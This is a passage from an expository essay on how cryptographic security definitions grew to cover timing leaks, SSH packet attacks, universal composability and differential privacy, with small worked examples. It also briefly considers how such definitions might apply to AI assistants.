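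The Goldwasser–Micali scheme fails this test. With N = 77, suppose the challenge is 24. The adversary multiplies it by the square 4 and submits the result, 19 modulo 77. This is a different ciphertext, so the referee has to decrypt it, but multiplying by a square doesn't change the encrypted bit. The referee returns 1, and the adversary wins. The original security proof can't rule this out because the solver in that proof runs the adversary without knowing the factors of N, so it can't answer the adversary's decryption queries.

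No sensible server would offer a full decryption oracle, but a definition that gives the adversary one also covers servers that reveal less. An adversary that receives the whole message can check its format, so an error message about the format gives it no new information. Koblitz and Menezes point out that Bleichenbacher's method would have failed against an RSA protocol with this kind of security. Version 2 of PKCS #1 adopted a padding method by Bellare and Rogaway that aims to make it infeasible to construct a valid ciphertext without already knowing the message inside, so that the adversary learns nothing useful from decryptions.

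Even so, the referee in the game can reject a ciphertext in only one way. A program that follows version 2 can still be vulnerable if it reveals which decryption step failed.

### Running time and other leaks

The decryption oracle gives the attacker the server's answers but not the time each one takes. In *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, Paul Kocher (1996) showed that an attacker could work out a secret key from running times. To decrypt an RSA ciphertext, a program raises it to a secret power modulo N. A simple program goes through the binary digits of the secret exponent. It squares a running product for each digit and, if the digit is 1, multiplies it by the ciphertext.

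Suppose the attacker has recorded many ciphertexts and their decryption times, and already knows the first ten digits of the secret key. She can repeat the first ten rounds herself for each ciphertext. She then knows which multiplication the program would do next if the eleventh digit were 1, and for some ciphertexts that multiplication is unusually slow. If the program takes longer on those ciphertexts, the digit is probably 1; otherwise it is probably 0. She can use the same recordings to find the twelfth digit.

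Kocher tested the method on a 120-megahertz Pentium computer, on which one exponentiation took about 0.42 seconds. The times had a standard deviation of only 235 microseconds, but with 250 timings he could tell a correct guess about the next part of the exponent from an incorrect one in 88.5 per cent of 2,450 comparisons. The attacker can also detect a wrong guess later, because her subsequent predictions no longer match the times. Kocher's measurements were accurate and came from a machine he controlled, and noisier ones would require more samples.

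The obvious repair is to make every operation take the same time, but compilers and memory caches make this difficult. Another is to add random delays. In Kocher's example, delays with a standard deviation of one second raise the number of measurements needed from a thousand to ten million, which he considered an inadequate margin. He recommended blinding, in which the program picks a secret random number v, multiplies the ciphertext by vᵉ, decrypts the product and divides the result by v. This works because multiplying an RSA ciphertext by vᵉ multiplies its decryption by v, the same property that Bleichenbacher's attack exploits. The attacker no longer knows which number the program is working on, so she can't predict which multiplications will be slow. Kocher conceded that blinding "does not provably prevent timing attacks", because somebody could design a program whose times still revealed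 the exponent.

A proof can cover such leaks only if the definition includes them. In *Physically Observable Cryptography* (2004), Micali and Reyzin proposed a general model that adds a leakage function to the interface. The function takes the internal state of the computation and returns what a physical measurement would show, such as running time or power consumption. One possible leakage function returns the whole key, so no scheme could be secure against all of them, and each model has to restrict the leakage in some way.

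Micali and Reyzin assumed that only computation leaks information, so parts of the key that the device isn't using stay hidden. The device can then use the hidden parts to refresh the rest. But as *Overcoming the Hole in the Bucket* points out, this assumption fails for a cold-boot attack, in which somebody cuts the power and reads a key out of the memory chips even though no computation is using it.

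A different restriction limits the amount of leakage instead of its source. *Leakage-Resilient Cryptography from Minimal Assumptions* describes the bounded-leakage model, in which the adversary may choose any functions f of the secret key sk and receive f(sk), as long as the answers total at most ℓ bits. If the key has 2,048 bits and ℓ = 500, the adversary could ask for the first 500 bits of the key, or for 500 yes-or-no facts about the whole key. For encryption, these queries must stop before the adversary receives the challenge. Otherwise it could choose a function that decrypts the challenge and returns the single bit b.

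As of 2026, no single leakage model fits every device. A proof in any such model applies to a device only if the device leaks no more than the model allows, which engineers have to establish by measurement. This may be hard, because one recording of a chip's power consumption can contain far more bits than the chip's key. Much of the recording is noise, but an engineer who wants to apply a bound of 500 bits has to show how much of it is signal.

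### A proof about complete packets

Secure Shell (SSH) is a protocol for logging in to remote computers. It encrypts data in packets and adds a message authentication code, a keyed checksum that lets the receiver detect changes. In 2002 Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre showed that the standard version was insecure in theory, because an adversary with enough control over the network could tell which of two chosen messages had been sent. They proposed several small changes and proved each resulting version secure against chosen-ciphertext attack.

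Albrecht, Paterson and Watson then found a way to recover plaintext from the standard version of SSH, described in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH* (2009). The attack would also work against one of the versions with a security proof.

The attack uses the packet's length, which SSH encrypts in the first four bytes. The server must decrypt this field to determine how much data to wait for, and it can check the code only once all the data has arrived. The attacker takes a block of ciphertext she wants to read and sends it as the start of a new packet. The server decrypts it and treats the first 32 bits as the length. She then sends random data a block at a time until the server reports that the code is wrong. She can work out the 32 bits from the amount of data she had to send.

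These are not yet the original plaintext, because SSH commonly used a method called cipher block chaining. Before encrypting a block pᵢ, the sender combines it with the previous ciphertext block:

cᵢ = F(cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ pᵢ),

where F is the cipher under the secret key and ⊕ gives 0 where two bits agree and 1 where they differ. When the block appears in a new place, the server combines its decryption with a different neighbour. The attacker has seen both neighbours on the network, so she can undo one and apply the other.

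OpenSSH, the most common implementation, closed the connection if the supposed length was above 262,144 bytes or didn't fit the cipher's block size. These checks made the attack less likely to succeed, since a random block usually fails them. With a 128-bit cipher, the attacker could recover 14 bits with probability 2⁻¹⁴ (one in 16,384) and 32 bits with probability 2⁻¹⁸ (one in 262,144). A blind guess of 14 bits is as likely to be right, but with this attack she knows when she has succeeded. If a program reconnects automatically and sends the same password each time, she can keep trying.

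Albrecht and colleagues implemented the attack in a virtual network. To save time, they first altered the server so that a random length passed the first check about one time in four, and then recovered 32 bits reliably. Against the unaltered server, they recovered 14 bits several times but did not recover 32 bits in the time they had. The experiment therefore confirms the mechanism, but the figure of 2⁻¹⁸ comes from calculation.

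The proof did not cover this attack because its model of decryption took a complete ciphertext and returned either a message or a single error symbol. The model had no length field, and the adversary could not send part of a packet and wait. Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre had recognised that decryption could fail in several ways, but the adversary in their model could not tell the failures apart.

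Against the broken version, the attack wins the ordinary indistinguishability game every time if the server behaves as OpenSSH did. The adversary chooses two messages that differ only in their second block, which starts with an acceptable packet length in one and with zeros in the other. It then sends the server the second block of the challenge ciphertext as the start of a new packet. The server waits for more data if the block contained the acceptable length and closes the connection if it contained zeros, so the adversary learns which message was encrypted.

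OpenSSH's developers first made the two length errors look the same, which stopped the 14-bit attack but not the 32-bit one. Replacing chaining with counter mode was a more thorough repair, because moving a block then no longer reveals its plaintext. Paterson and Watson (2010), in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, analysed the counter-mode version in a model that includes the encrypted length and lets ciphertext arrive in pieces. Boldyreva and colleagues later extended the approach to other schemes.

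OpenSSH also changed how it handled chained packets, but *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites* (Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues, 2016) found that an attacker could get around the change by timing the check of the authentication code instead of counting bytes. The paper also proved security for three other modes that OpenSSH offered, using descriptions taken from its code.

### What a proof is worth after an attack

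Cryptographers could repair the definitions because they could describe each new channel exactly, as a set of questions the adversary may ask and a rule for answering them. They also did not need to change the winning condition, because an adversary that uses error messages, running times or half-finished packets is still trying to learn something about the message, and the referee can still check whether it has guessed b.

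Koblitz and Menezes thought people put too much trust in such proofs. They argued that the theorem-and-proof approach is often of limited relevance to cryptography and leads to papers that are "confusing and misleading". A proof can't guarantee resistance to attacks outside its definition, and they listed running time, power consumption and error messages among the things the usual definitions omit. The *Journal of Cryptology* published their article in 2007 as a position paper, with an *Editor's Note* (2007) acknowledging that some cryptographers thought it unsuitable for the journal.

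A definition can also be exact and exclude nothing. *Breaking Provably Secure Systems* (2010), a post on Richard Lipton's blog, recounts the writer's meeting with a man who believed that a certain formula expressed the absence of leaks in his operating system. The writer proved on a blackboard that every function satisfied the formula. The man was not embarrassed, and said his team would have to find another formula to prove.

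Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, called the claims of Koblitz and Menezes "utterly wrong". He concluded that designers can justify assumptions about an adversary's computing power but not about its strategy, because the adversary acts after the designer has finished, and usually in a way the designer didn't expect. This is a good argument against relying on a list of known attacks. But a definition also makes an assumption about the adversary's interface to the system, which is separate from its computing power. Apart from wasted guesses, the attacker in Kocher's timing attack does only about four times as much calculation as the computer she is attacking.

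A better reply comes from Goldreich, who requires designers to state their goals and assumptions clearly and connect them by a rigorous argument. If the argument is correct and the system still fails, one of the assumptions must be false. Albrecht and colleagues could therefore compare the 2002 model with OpenSSH and identify the features the model had left out, which the next model included. Nobody could do this for a cipher whose only support was that it had resisted attack so far. Goldwasser calls security proofs "proofs of secure design", which more accurately describes what the 2002 proof established.

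The reply is more useful to the designer of the next system than to people who rely on the current one. The proof did not show these users in advance which assumption would fail, and after the attack they still had to replace their software. In late 2015, seven years after the first public warning about SSH, a scan of the internet found 130,980 OpenSSH servers still vulnerable to the original attack. Another 886,449 servers running a smaller program called Dropbear were vulnerable to a variant of it.

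## Protocols that must stay secure whatever runs beside them: Canetti, 2001

A protocol can fail because of what other people do at the same time, even if nobody learns its secrets. Suppose an auction house takes sealed bids over the internet. A commitment scheme lets each bidder fix a bid before the deadline without revealing it. The bidder uses a random number to compute a commitment, a number that hides the bid, and sends it to the auction house. After the deadline, she opens the commitment by revealing the bid and the random number. It should be infeasible to open the same commitment to a different bid.

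An auction also needs to stop anyone who sees a commitment to an unknown bid b from producing a commitment to b + 1, as Fischlin and Fischlin (2009) point out in *Efficient Non-malleable Commitment Schemes*. Most known schemes allow such changes. In one common scheme, everyone knows a prime p and two numbers g and h, and the commitment to b is gᵇhʳ mod p for a random r. In a small example, p = 23, g = 2 and h = 3, and bids and random numbers range from 0 to 10. Alice bids 5, picks r = 4 and sends 2⁵ × 3⁴ mod 23, which is 16. Her rival Bob doubles this and sends 32 mod 23, which is 9. When Alice opens her commitment with the numbers 5 and 4, Bob opens his with 6 and 4. His numbers pass the check because 2⁶ × 3⁴ mod 23 is also 9, and he wins by one unit.

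Bob knew nothing about Alice's bid when he made his own. For every bid from 0 to 10, exactly one r gives 16, so the commitment has perfect secrecy in Shannon's sense.

Semantic security doesn't prevent this either. *Non-Malleability*, by Dwork and Naor, gives an example in which Alice and Bob each encrypt a random bit under a judge's public key, and the result of their coin toss is 1 if the bits differ. Suppose they use the Goldwasser–Micali scheme with N = 77 and y = 6, and Alice sends 24. Bob multiplies this by 6 and sends the product, 67 modulo 77, which encrypts the opposite bit. He can force a result of 1 every time without knowing either bit.

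### From one context to all of them

Dolev, Dwork and Naor (1991) defined the missing property, non-malleability, in *Non-malleable cryptography*. A scheme is non-malleable if seeing one ciphertext or commitment doesn't help anyone make a different one with related contents. But the standard definition for commitments considers only other copies of the same scheme. Canetti and Fischlin, in *Universally Composable Commitments*, note that it is easy to devise two schemes that are each non-malleable alone, but where a commitment in the first helps an adversary make a related commitment in the second. Bob could then use Alice's bid at one auction house to make a related bid for a similar painting at another house that uses different software.

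Cryptographers could extend the definition to cover two auction houses, and then each new case as it came up. Canetti (2001), in *Universally Composable Security*, observed that this approach leads to ever more complicated definitions, each limited to the contexts somebody has thought of. A list of attacks has the same weakness. His alternative, universally composable (UC) security, considers a single run of a protocol but requires that run to be secure whatever surrounds it.

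### The real world and the ideal world

The definition compares two worlds. In the real world, a committer and a receiver run the protocol. An adversary reads and delivers their messages and may take control of either party.

In the ideal world, the parties give their inputs to an ideal functionality, an incorruptible party that does exactly the task. For commitment to a single bit, it follows two rules:

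1. When the committer submits a bit b, the functionality records it and tells the receiver and the adversary that a commitment exists. It ignores any further attempt to commit.
2. When the committer asks to open the commitment, the functionality sends b to the receiver and the adversary.

Bob's trick is impossible here, because he never receives a number that he could double.

A simulator takes the adversary's place in the ideal world. It has only what the functionality sends it and the information held by any parties it controls. From this it must produce everything the adversary would have reported in the real world, including convincing fake protocol messages.

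Both worlds also contain an environment, an efficient program that represents everything outside the protocol, such as other protocols, their attackers and human users. It supplies all the inputs, reads all the outputs and can exchange messages with the adversary or simulator at any time. At the end it outputs a bit, its guess about which world it is in.

A protocol π UC-realises an ideal functionality F if, for every efficient adversary A, there is a simulator S such that, for every efficient environment Z,

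|P(Z outputs 1 with π and A) − P(Z outputs 1 with F and S)| ≤ ε(n),

where ε is negligible. The order of the quantifiers means that a designer may build a different simulator for each attack, but each simulator must then work in every environment. The adversary class now includes surroundings as well as attackers, and they succeed if the environment can tell the worlds apart. The baseline is whatever an attacker could do in the ideal world. If the receiver learns the bid when Alice opens it, the protocol has not failed, since the same thing happens with the functionality.

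Canetti's earlier definition, from 2000, let the environment supply inputs before the protocol started and see the outputs after it finished. Some natural protocols satisfied that definition but became insecure when as few as two copies ran at the same time. In the UC definition, the environment can exchange information with the adversary after every message, so information from one protocol can affect another before either has finished.

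This rules out a standard proof technique called rewinding, in which a simulator runs the adversary, records its reply, restores it to an earlier state and sends it a different message. The simulator can then combine two replies that a real attacker would never give in a single run. But the environment represents the rest of the network, and a simulator can't undo messages the network has already received.

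### The composition theorem

Suppose a designer writes an auction protocol in which every bidder uses the ideal functionality, then replaces each copy of the functionality with a protocol that UC-realises it. By the composition theorem, for every efficient adversary against the new auction, there is an adversary against the original one such that no efficient environment can tell the two auctions apart. So if the original auction was fair, the new one is too.

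If Alice's bid is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 9, and Bob knows only that she has made one, he can outbid her by exactly one unit at most a tenth of the time. With the scheme that let him double her commitment, he could do it every time. An environment that compared the two bids could detect the difference, so, by the theorem, the scheme doesn't UC-realise the functionality.

The theorem holds because everything outside any one commitment, including the rest of the auction and everything else on the network, forms a single efficient program. The definition already covers that program as one of the possible environments, so the designer can replace the ideal copies one at a time. The small differences from each replacement add up, as in the argument that the Goldwasser–Micali scheme hides a whole message and not only single bits.

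Canetti and Fischlin used the theorem to build a zero-knowledge proof that a network contains a route through every point exactly once and back to the start. The prover makes a shuffled copy of the network and commits to the shuffle and to which points are connected. The verifier tosses a coin. On heads the prover opens all the commitments, to show that the copy is genuine, and on tails she opens only those for the connections along the route. A prover who doesn't know a route can prepare for only one of these outcomes, so over n repetitions she goes undetected with probability 2⁻ⁿ. With ideal commitments, the proof of security needs no computational assumption. The designer can analyse this simple version and leave the cryptography to whoever builds the commitment protocol.

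### Why two parties can't do it alone

Canetti and Fischlin proved that no commitment protocol can satisfy the definition if the two parties have only a connection between them, no matter which mathematical problems are hard.

Suppose such a protocol exists, and an environment picks a random bit b and runs the honest committer's program itself. The adversary controls the committer but only passes the environment's messages to the honest receiver. Later the environment opens the commitment and checks that the receiver outputs b. This check succeeds in the real world. In the ideal world, the receiver outputs whatever bit the simulator gave the functionality during the commitment phase. For the check to succeed there too, the simulator must have computed b from the committer's messages before the opening, without rewinding.

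An honest committer would send the same messages, so a dishonest receiver can run the simulator's program on them and learn b before the committer opens the commitment. In the ideal world, the receiver would know only that a commitment exists and could guess b correctly only half the time. An environment can therefore tell the two worlds apart, which contradicts the assumption that the protocol was secure.

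The same obstacle affects other basic tasks. In *Treading the Impossible*, Canetti reports that two parties cannot UC-realise the natural functionalities for coin tossing or zero-knowledge proofs on their own. The result doesn't apply if other parties, such as dedicated servers, help and a majority of all participants stay honest.

### A public string with a secret behind it

In the impossibility proof, the dishonest receiver can do everything the simulator can. This is no longer true with a common reference string, a public string drawn at random from a specified distribution before the protocol starts. In the ideal world, the simulator draws the string itself, so it can know secrets about the string that no real party knows. Canetti and Fischlin justify letting the simulator draw the string by pointing out that the ideal functionality never uses it, so the functionality's guarantees hold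 however the string was chosen.

In their reusable scheme, the string contains a public encryption key and two functions, f₀ and f₁. Without a secret, nobody can feasibly find x₀ and x₁ such that f₀(x₀) = f₁(x₁). To commit to a bit b, the committer picks a random x and sends f_b(x) with two ciphertexts. If b = 0, the first encrypts x and the second encrypts only zeros. If b = 1, the order is reversed. To open the commitment, she reveals b, x and the coin tosses she used to encrypt x, but she never opens the ciphertext of zeros.

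A simulator with the decryption key can find the committed bit by decrypting the first ciphertext and checking whether its contents match f₀. If it also has the secret behind the two functions, it can find an x₀ and an x₁ that give the same value, encrypt both, and later open the commitment as either 0 or 1. The receiver can't tell that the unopened ciphertext contains something other than zeros. The encryption must be secure against chosen-ciphertext attack because the simulator has to decrypt an adversary's commitments. Each ciphertext also contains the committer's identity, so Bob can't submit a copy of Alice's commitment as his own.

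*Universally Composable Two-Party and Multi-Party Secure Computation* (Canetti, Lindell and colleagues, 2002) extended the approach from commitment to general computation with a reference string. But the participants must trust whoever generates the string. If an auction house generated it and kept the secrets used to generate it, the house could read every sealed bid early and open its own bids to any value. Canetti warns that nobody could detect this.

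The string must also come from the right distribution. Canetti, Pass and shelat, in *Cryptography from Sunspots*, noted that existing security analyses failed if the actual distribution differed even slightly from the specified one. This makes it hard to take the string from sources nobody controls, such as stock prices or astronomical measurements, because their exact distribution is unknown. Alternatively, each party can register a key with a server of its choice. It then has to trust only that server to keep its key secret, and needs the other servers only to ensure that the keys they register are properly formed.

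A shared string can connect protocols that were supposed to be separate. The composition theorem applies only if each copy of a protocol has its own string, or if a designer analyses all the copies that share one as a single protocol. It gives no guarantee about an unrelated program that uses the same string in another way. A generalised definition from 2007 lets the environment use the shared set-up too, but is harder to satisfy. For example, *GUC-Secure Commitments via Random Oracles* (2022) proves that no scheme with one message to commit and one to open can meet this definition when the set-up is one type of shared random function.

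Others have tried to avoid trusted set-up by weakening the definition, as Prabhakaran and Sahai did in *New Notions of Security* (2004). Canetti accepts that some relaxed definitions are meaningful, but argues that any definition two parties can meet without set-up cannot guarantee both general composition and all the security expected of a protocol running alone.

### Writing the ideal functionality

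The UC definition can cover surroundings that nobody has described, because surroundings affect the protocol only through its inputs, its outputs and the adversary. The environment may use any information, including outside information about the bidders. But it can't use a channel that the model omits, and the running times that Kocher exploited may be one such channel.

The definition also depends on a complete statement of what should happen, so an ideal functionality has to specify what the adversary may learn and influence as well as the correct outputs. For example, the commitment functionality reveals that a commitment exists and does not force the committer to open it. A bidder who regrets her bid can therefore refuse to reveal it, even if the protocol is perfect, and the auction needs a separate rule for this.

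Some tasks are easy to specify completely. Yael Kalai, a cryptographer at MIT, works on short proofs that a remote computer has done a calculation correctly. In Woods's 2025 profile, *The Expanding Frontier of Modern Cryptography with MIT CSAIL Professor Yael Kalai*, Kalai contrasts this with checking the work of an AI system. Someone who rents a cloud computer knows what they want to compute, so the ideal functionality only has to take a program and an input, run the program and return the result. A person who consults an AI system may "just want an answer," in her words, and know neither the input nor how the system should compute the answer.

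Suppose a user asks a general assistant whether to accept a job in another city. An ideal functionality for the assistant would need a rule that separates acceptable from unacceptable answers to this and every other question a user might ask. The right answer may depend on facts the user didn't mention, such as a partner's job or a sick parent, so the functionality would also need a rule for when to ask. It would have to specify what an answer may reveal about other users and, if the assistant reads web pages, how much their authors may influence the assistant. For example, a restaurant's page should be able to change a dinner recommendation but not make the assistant forward the user's email.

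An ideal functionality is a program. The one for commitment is a few lines long, and the bidders need cryptography only because they have nobody they all trust to run it. Anyone who could write the full program for a general assistant would already have an assistant that gave acceptable answers, and would need cryptography only to let other people use it safely.

A designer could avoid the difficulty by defining the functionality as a party that runs a particular AI model and returns its output. A protocol that realised this functionality would protect users from a provider who secretly substituted a cheaper model. But if the model gave dangerous advice, the ideal functionality would give the same advice, so the protocol would still satisfy the definition.

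Functionalities are easier to write for some of the things an assistant does. A payment functionality might pay only bills the user has approved, up to a fixed monthly limit. A protocol that UC-realised it would follow those rules whatever other software was running, but the guarantee would not cover the assistant's advice about which bills to approve.

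## Privacy in statistical databases: Dalenius's goal and Dwork's replacement

Suppose several hospitals want to publish the average age of people with a rare disease without showing one another their records. A protocol that meets Canetti's definition can compute the average and reveal nothing else. But if only one person has the disease, the average is that person's age. The protocol doesn't prevent this, so somebody still has to decide which answers are safe to publish.

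The statistician Tore Dalenius defined disclosure in 1977, five years before Goldwasser and Micali's first paper. Under his definition, a publication discloses something about a person if it lets a reader estimate any characteristic of that person more accurately than the reader could without it. The reader may combine the statistics with information from any other source, and the person need not have taken part in the survey.

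The US Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure and Disclosure-Avoidance Techniques* (1978) reprinted the definition and gave examples. In one, a table shows that the 36 people in a state who receive a certain benefit get an average of $190 a month. A reader who knows that the legal maximum is also $190 can infer that each of them gets exactly $190. If the maximum is $192, she can infer that nobody gets less than $120, because even if the other 35 received the maximum, the last would need $120 to bring the average to $190.

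*From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) writes the absence of disclosure as

P(fact | publication) ≈ P(fact), for every person and every fact about them.

Dalenius's goal is Shannon's perfect secrecy with "approximately equal" in place of "equal" and a table of statistics in place of the ciphertext. Dalenius did not expect anyone to achieve it. He considered eliminating disclosure "not operationally feasible" (quoted in Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017, *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*). The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology thought that requiring zero risk would end a large proportion of government releases. Both aimed to keep disclosure small, but neither had shown that a better method of publication could not eliminate it.

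### A proof that no useful database can meet the goal

In 2006 Cynthia Dwork proved in *Differential Privacy* that none could. In her example, the exact height of Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is secret, and a database publishes the average heights of women of different nationalities. Somebody knows that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That fact alone reveals little, but with the published average he can work out her exact height. He can do this even if Gross is not in the database and is not Lithuanian.

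The general proof, which Dwork developed with Moni Naor, uses a one-time pad. Suppose a hospital is about to publish whether a new drug worked better than a placebo, and both results are equally likely. An informant who has seen the records wants to tell an outsider whether Ann, one of the patients, has HIV. He writes "same" if Ann has HIV and the drug worked, or if neither is true, and "different" otherwise. Before publication, the outsider learns nothing about Ann's diagnosis from this note, because the trial result hides it just as a coin toss hid the message in Shannon's example. Once the hospital publishes the result, the outsider can combine it with the note to work out the diagnosis.

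The theorem covers any method of publication and any rule for deciding what counts as a breach of privacy. It compares an adversary A, who has the publication and the informant's note z, with a simulator A*, who has only the note. For every method and rule there are an informant and an adversary such that, whatever the simulator does,

P(A finds a breach) − P(A* finds a breach) ≥ Δ,

where Δ is close to 1. The theorem has conditions. Readers must learn answers from the publication that they could not have predicted, since otherwise there is nothing to use as a pad. The records must almost always contain a secret worth finding, and the publication must not already reveal it to people with no outside information.

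*On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) calculates how unpredictable the answers must be for the attack to work when readers learn them exactly. To hide a 20-bit secret with an error of one in a thousand, the informant needs answers that nobody could guess in advance with probability above about 2⁻⁸⁰. If the records contain such a secret 99 per cent of the time and the publication alone reveals it at most 1 per cent of the time, Δ is about 0.98.

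Adding random noise to the answers does not prevent the attack. The informant can't predict exactly which answers the adversary will see, but he can use an error-correcting method that produces the same pad from any answers close enough to the true ones. If the answers are too noisy for this, they may also be too noisy to be useful. Limiting the adversary's computing power, which had made secrecy possible with short keys, doesn't help either, because as long as the secret is easy to find in the records, the informant and the adversary do little more work than the publisher and an ordinary reader.

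Dwork and Naor conceded that their adversary was "arguably contrived", and few people would write a note like the informant's. The height example is less artificial, since people often compare someone with an average. But a definition meant to cover all outside knowledge has to cover contrived knowledge too. Dwork and Naor concluded that the obstacle to Dalenius's goal was "usefulness itself". A database that publishes nothing, or only random numbers, does meet the goal.

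### Why the same argument fails against encryption

Dalenius's goal closely resembles semantic security, but only semantic security is achievable. Dwork attributed the difference to who reads the output. In encryption, only the receiver has the key, so a ciphertext can be useful to him and useless to an eavesdropper. With a published statistic, the researcher it is meant to inform may also be the adversary, and there is no key to separate the two roles.

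The informant's trick requires him to hide the secret under something that he can predict and that the adversary will later learn. Anyone with the hospital's records can work out the result of the trial before the hospital publishes it. But an informant who knows that a sender is about to encrypt "yes" cannot predict the ciphertext, because it also depends on the sender's coin tosses, so he and the eavesdropper share nothing that could serve as a pad.

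### Comparing two databases that differ in one person

Since Gross could lose her secret without being in the database, staying out of it would not have protected her. Dwork and her colleague Frank McSherry therefore stopped asking what a reader learns from a database and asked how much one person's participation changes the result. A randomised method of publication K is ε-differentially private if, for all databases D₁ and D₂ that differ in at most one person's record, and every set S of possible outputs,

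P(K(D₁) ∈ S) ≤ exp(ε) × P(K(D₂) ∈ S).

The inequality also holds with the two databases swapped, so it limits decreases in probability as well as increases. Dwork, McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith had introduced a related definition, called ε-indistinguishability, a few months earlier. An observer tries to tell which of two inputs produced an output, as in Goldwasser and Micali's game.

Here ε is a fixed number that the publisher chooses. Unlike ε in cryptography, it can't be negligible. The factors multiply, so removing c people changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most exp(cε). If 1,000 people answer a survey with ε = 0.0001, removing all of them changes no probability by a factor of more than exp(0.1), or about 1.11. The survey is useless because it would give almost the same results with no participants. Results that reveal anything about a group must therefore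 depend somewhat on each person in it.

Statisticians had used a method with this property long before it had a name. Tschantz and colleagues credit S. L. Warner, who introduced randomised response in 1965 as a way of asking embarrassing questions. In a common version, a respondent who is asked whether she has ever taken an illegal drug tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, she answers truthfully. If it lands tails, she tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, so she gives the true answer three times in four.

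| True answer | Probability of saying "yes" | Probability of saying "no" |
|---|---|---|
| yes | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| no | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Changing a respondent's true answer changes the probability of either reply by a factor of three. The other respondents toss their own coins, so their probabilities are unaffected and cancel out. The survey is therefore differentially private with ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. If someone thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the respondent had taken drugs, hearing her say "yes" should triple the odds, from 1:9 to 3:9. That raises the chance to 25 per cent, which still lets her plausibly deny it.

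The survey nevertheless gives a good estimate for the population. If 200 people in 1,000 have taken drugs, about 150 of them will say "yes", and so will about 200 of the other 800. A researcher who counts 350 "yes" replies can subtract the 250 she would expect if nobody had taken drugs, then double the remaining 100 to get 200. This estimate has a standard error of about 27 people.

If respondents trust the researcher with their true answers, she can publish a more accurate figure than with randomised response. Dwork's method adds random noise x to the true count, with a probability density proportional to exp(−|x|/σ). One person changes the count by at most 1, which changes the density at any point by a factor of at most exp(1/σ), so σ = 1/ε is enough. For ε = ln 3, the noise has a standard deviation of only 1.3 people. However, respondents must rely on the researcher to keep their true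 answers safe, whereas with randomised response she never has them.

Repeated questions weaken both methods. If a respondent answers the same question ten times with new coin tosses, her replies could change the odds by a factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049. The values of ε add up across surveys, so a publisher can at least calculate a limit on the total privacy loss. This resembles Canetti's composition theorem but is weaker, because under that theorem the adversary's total advantage remains negligible.

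### Any outside fact and any amount of computing

Suppose an insurer consults a differentially private database before deciding whether to cover Ann. Let z be everything else the insurer knows, and let S be the set of publications that would lead an insurer who knows z to refuse her. The inequality holds for every set of publications, so it holds for S. If Ann would have a 1 per cent chance of refusal with her data left out of the database, including her data can raise that chance to at most 3 per cent when ε = ln 3, or about 1.1 per cent when ε = 0.1.

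The argument works for any z and any method the insurer uses to get from the publication to a decision. He could use a computer with unlimited time, or even a rule that no computer could follow, because the rule only determines which publications belong to S. Like the one-time pad, differential privacy therefore doesn't require the assumption that some problem is hard to solve.

The guarantee holds even if the insurer also knows the method of publication. For the 2010 census, the US Census Bureau swapped some data between records and kept the details secret, for fear that people would use them to undo the protection. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Bureau published the source code for the 2020 census, which used differential privacy. Only the random choices have to stay secret, as Kerckhoffs had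 required of a cipher's key, so the guarantee fails if the insurer watches Ann toss her coins.

Dwork's impossibility theorem still applies, so someone who has the informant's note and reads the publication can learn Ann's diagnosis. But they would have been almost as likely to learn it if the hospital had deleted Ann's record before publishing, so the definition does not count the disclosure as a privacy failure of the database.

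### The smoker and the cancer study

A database that satisfies differential privacy can still badly harm a person. CPS-I, a large cancer study that ran from the 1950s to the 1970s, established that smoking causes cancer. Jarmin and colleagues point out that insurers may then have charged smokers more, including smokers who had never heard of the study. By Dalenius's definition, the study disclosed something about every smoker, because it let an insurer estimate each one's risk of cancer more accurately. Differential privacy doesn't count this harm as a privacy violation, because the study would have found the same link without any particular smoker's data.

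Jarmin and colleagues contrast this with a table showing that all ten 43-year-old men of a certain ethnicity in one postal district have cancer. Readers learn nothing about cancer in general from such a table, but they learn ten people's diagnoses. A differentially private publisher would have to add noise to it. With ε = 0.1, deleting all ten records could change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most about 2.7. For a group of a hundred, the limit is about 22,000, which is almost no protection. Dwork intended the protection to weaken as groups grow, since the purpose of the database is to publish facts about large groups.

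The two definitions differ as follows.

| | Dalenius's goal | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary class | everyone | everyone |
| Interface | the publication and any outside information | the publication and any outside information |
| Winning condition | a better estimate of any fact about a person | an outcome becomes more than exp(ε) times as likely |
| Baseline | what the adversary could learn without the publication | what would happen if the publisher left out that person's record |

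Unlike Goldwasser and Micali, Dwork did not limit the adversary's computing power, and she allowed every possible context. She gave up protection against what a database reveals about people in general and measured only the additional harm from including one person. Without this change, tolerating a fixed factor of exp(ε) would not have been enough, because the cancer study and the Lithuanian average can change a reader's beliefs by any amount.

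### Whether additional harm is the right thing to measure

From 2011 onwards, several computer scientists argued that differential privacy protects people less than it seems to when their records are related. Tschantz and colleagues illustrate this with Ada and her son Byron, who are considering joining a survey about a genetic disease. Suppose, to simplify, that either both have the disease or neither does, and that the survey uses randomised response. An outsider starts with a 10 per cent probability that Ada has it. If both say "yes", each reply triples the odds, so the odds increase ninefold and the probability rises to 50 per cent. The survey's ε appeared to limit the increase in the odds to a factor of three.

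Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala concluded that differential privacy assumes independent records, and wrote that "assumptionless privacy definitions are a myth". Tschantz and colleagues replied that the critics had confused correlation with causation. If Ada had stayed out of the survey, Byron's reply alone would have raised the probability to 25 per cent. Her own reply raised it from 25 to 50 per cent, the promised factor of three in the odds. This guarantee holds however closely Ada and Byron are related. Only the stronger claim, that the whole survey reveals little about Ada, requires independence.

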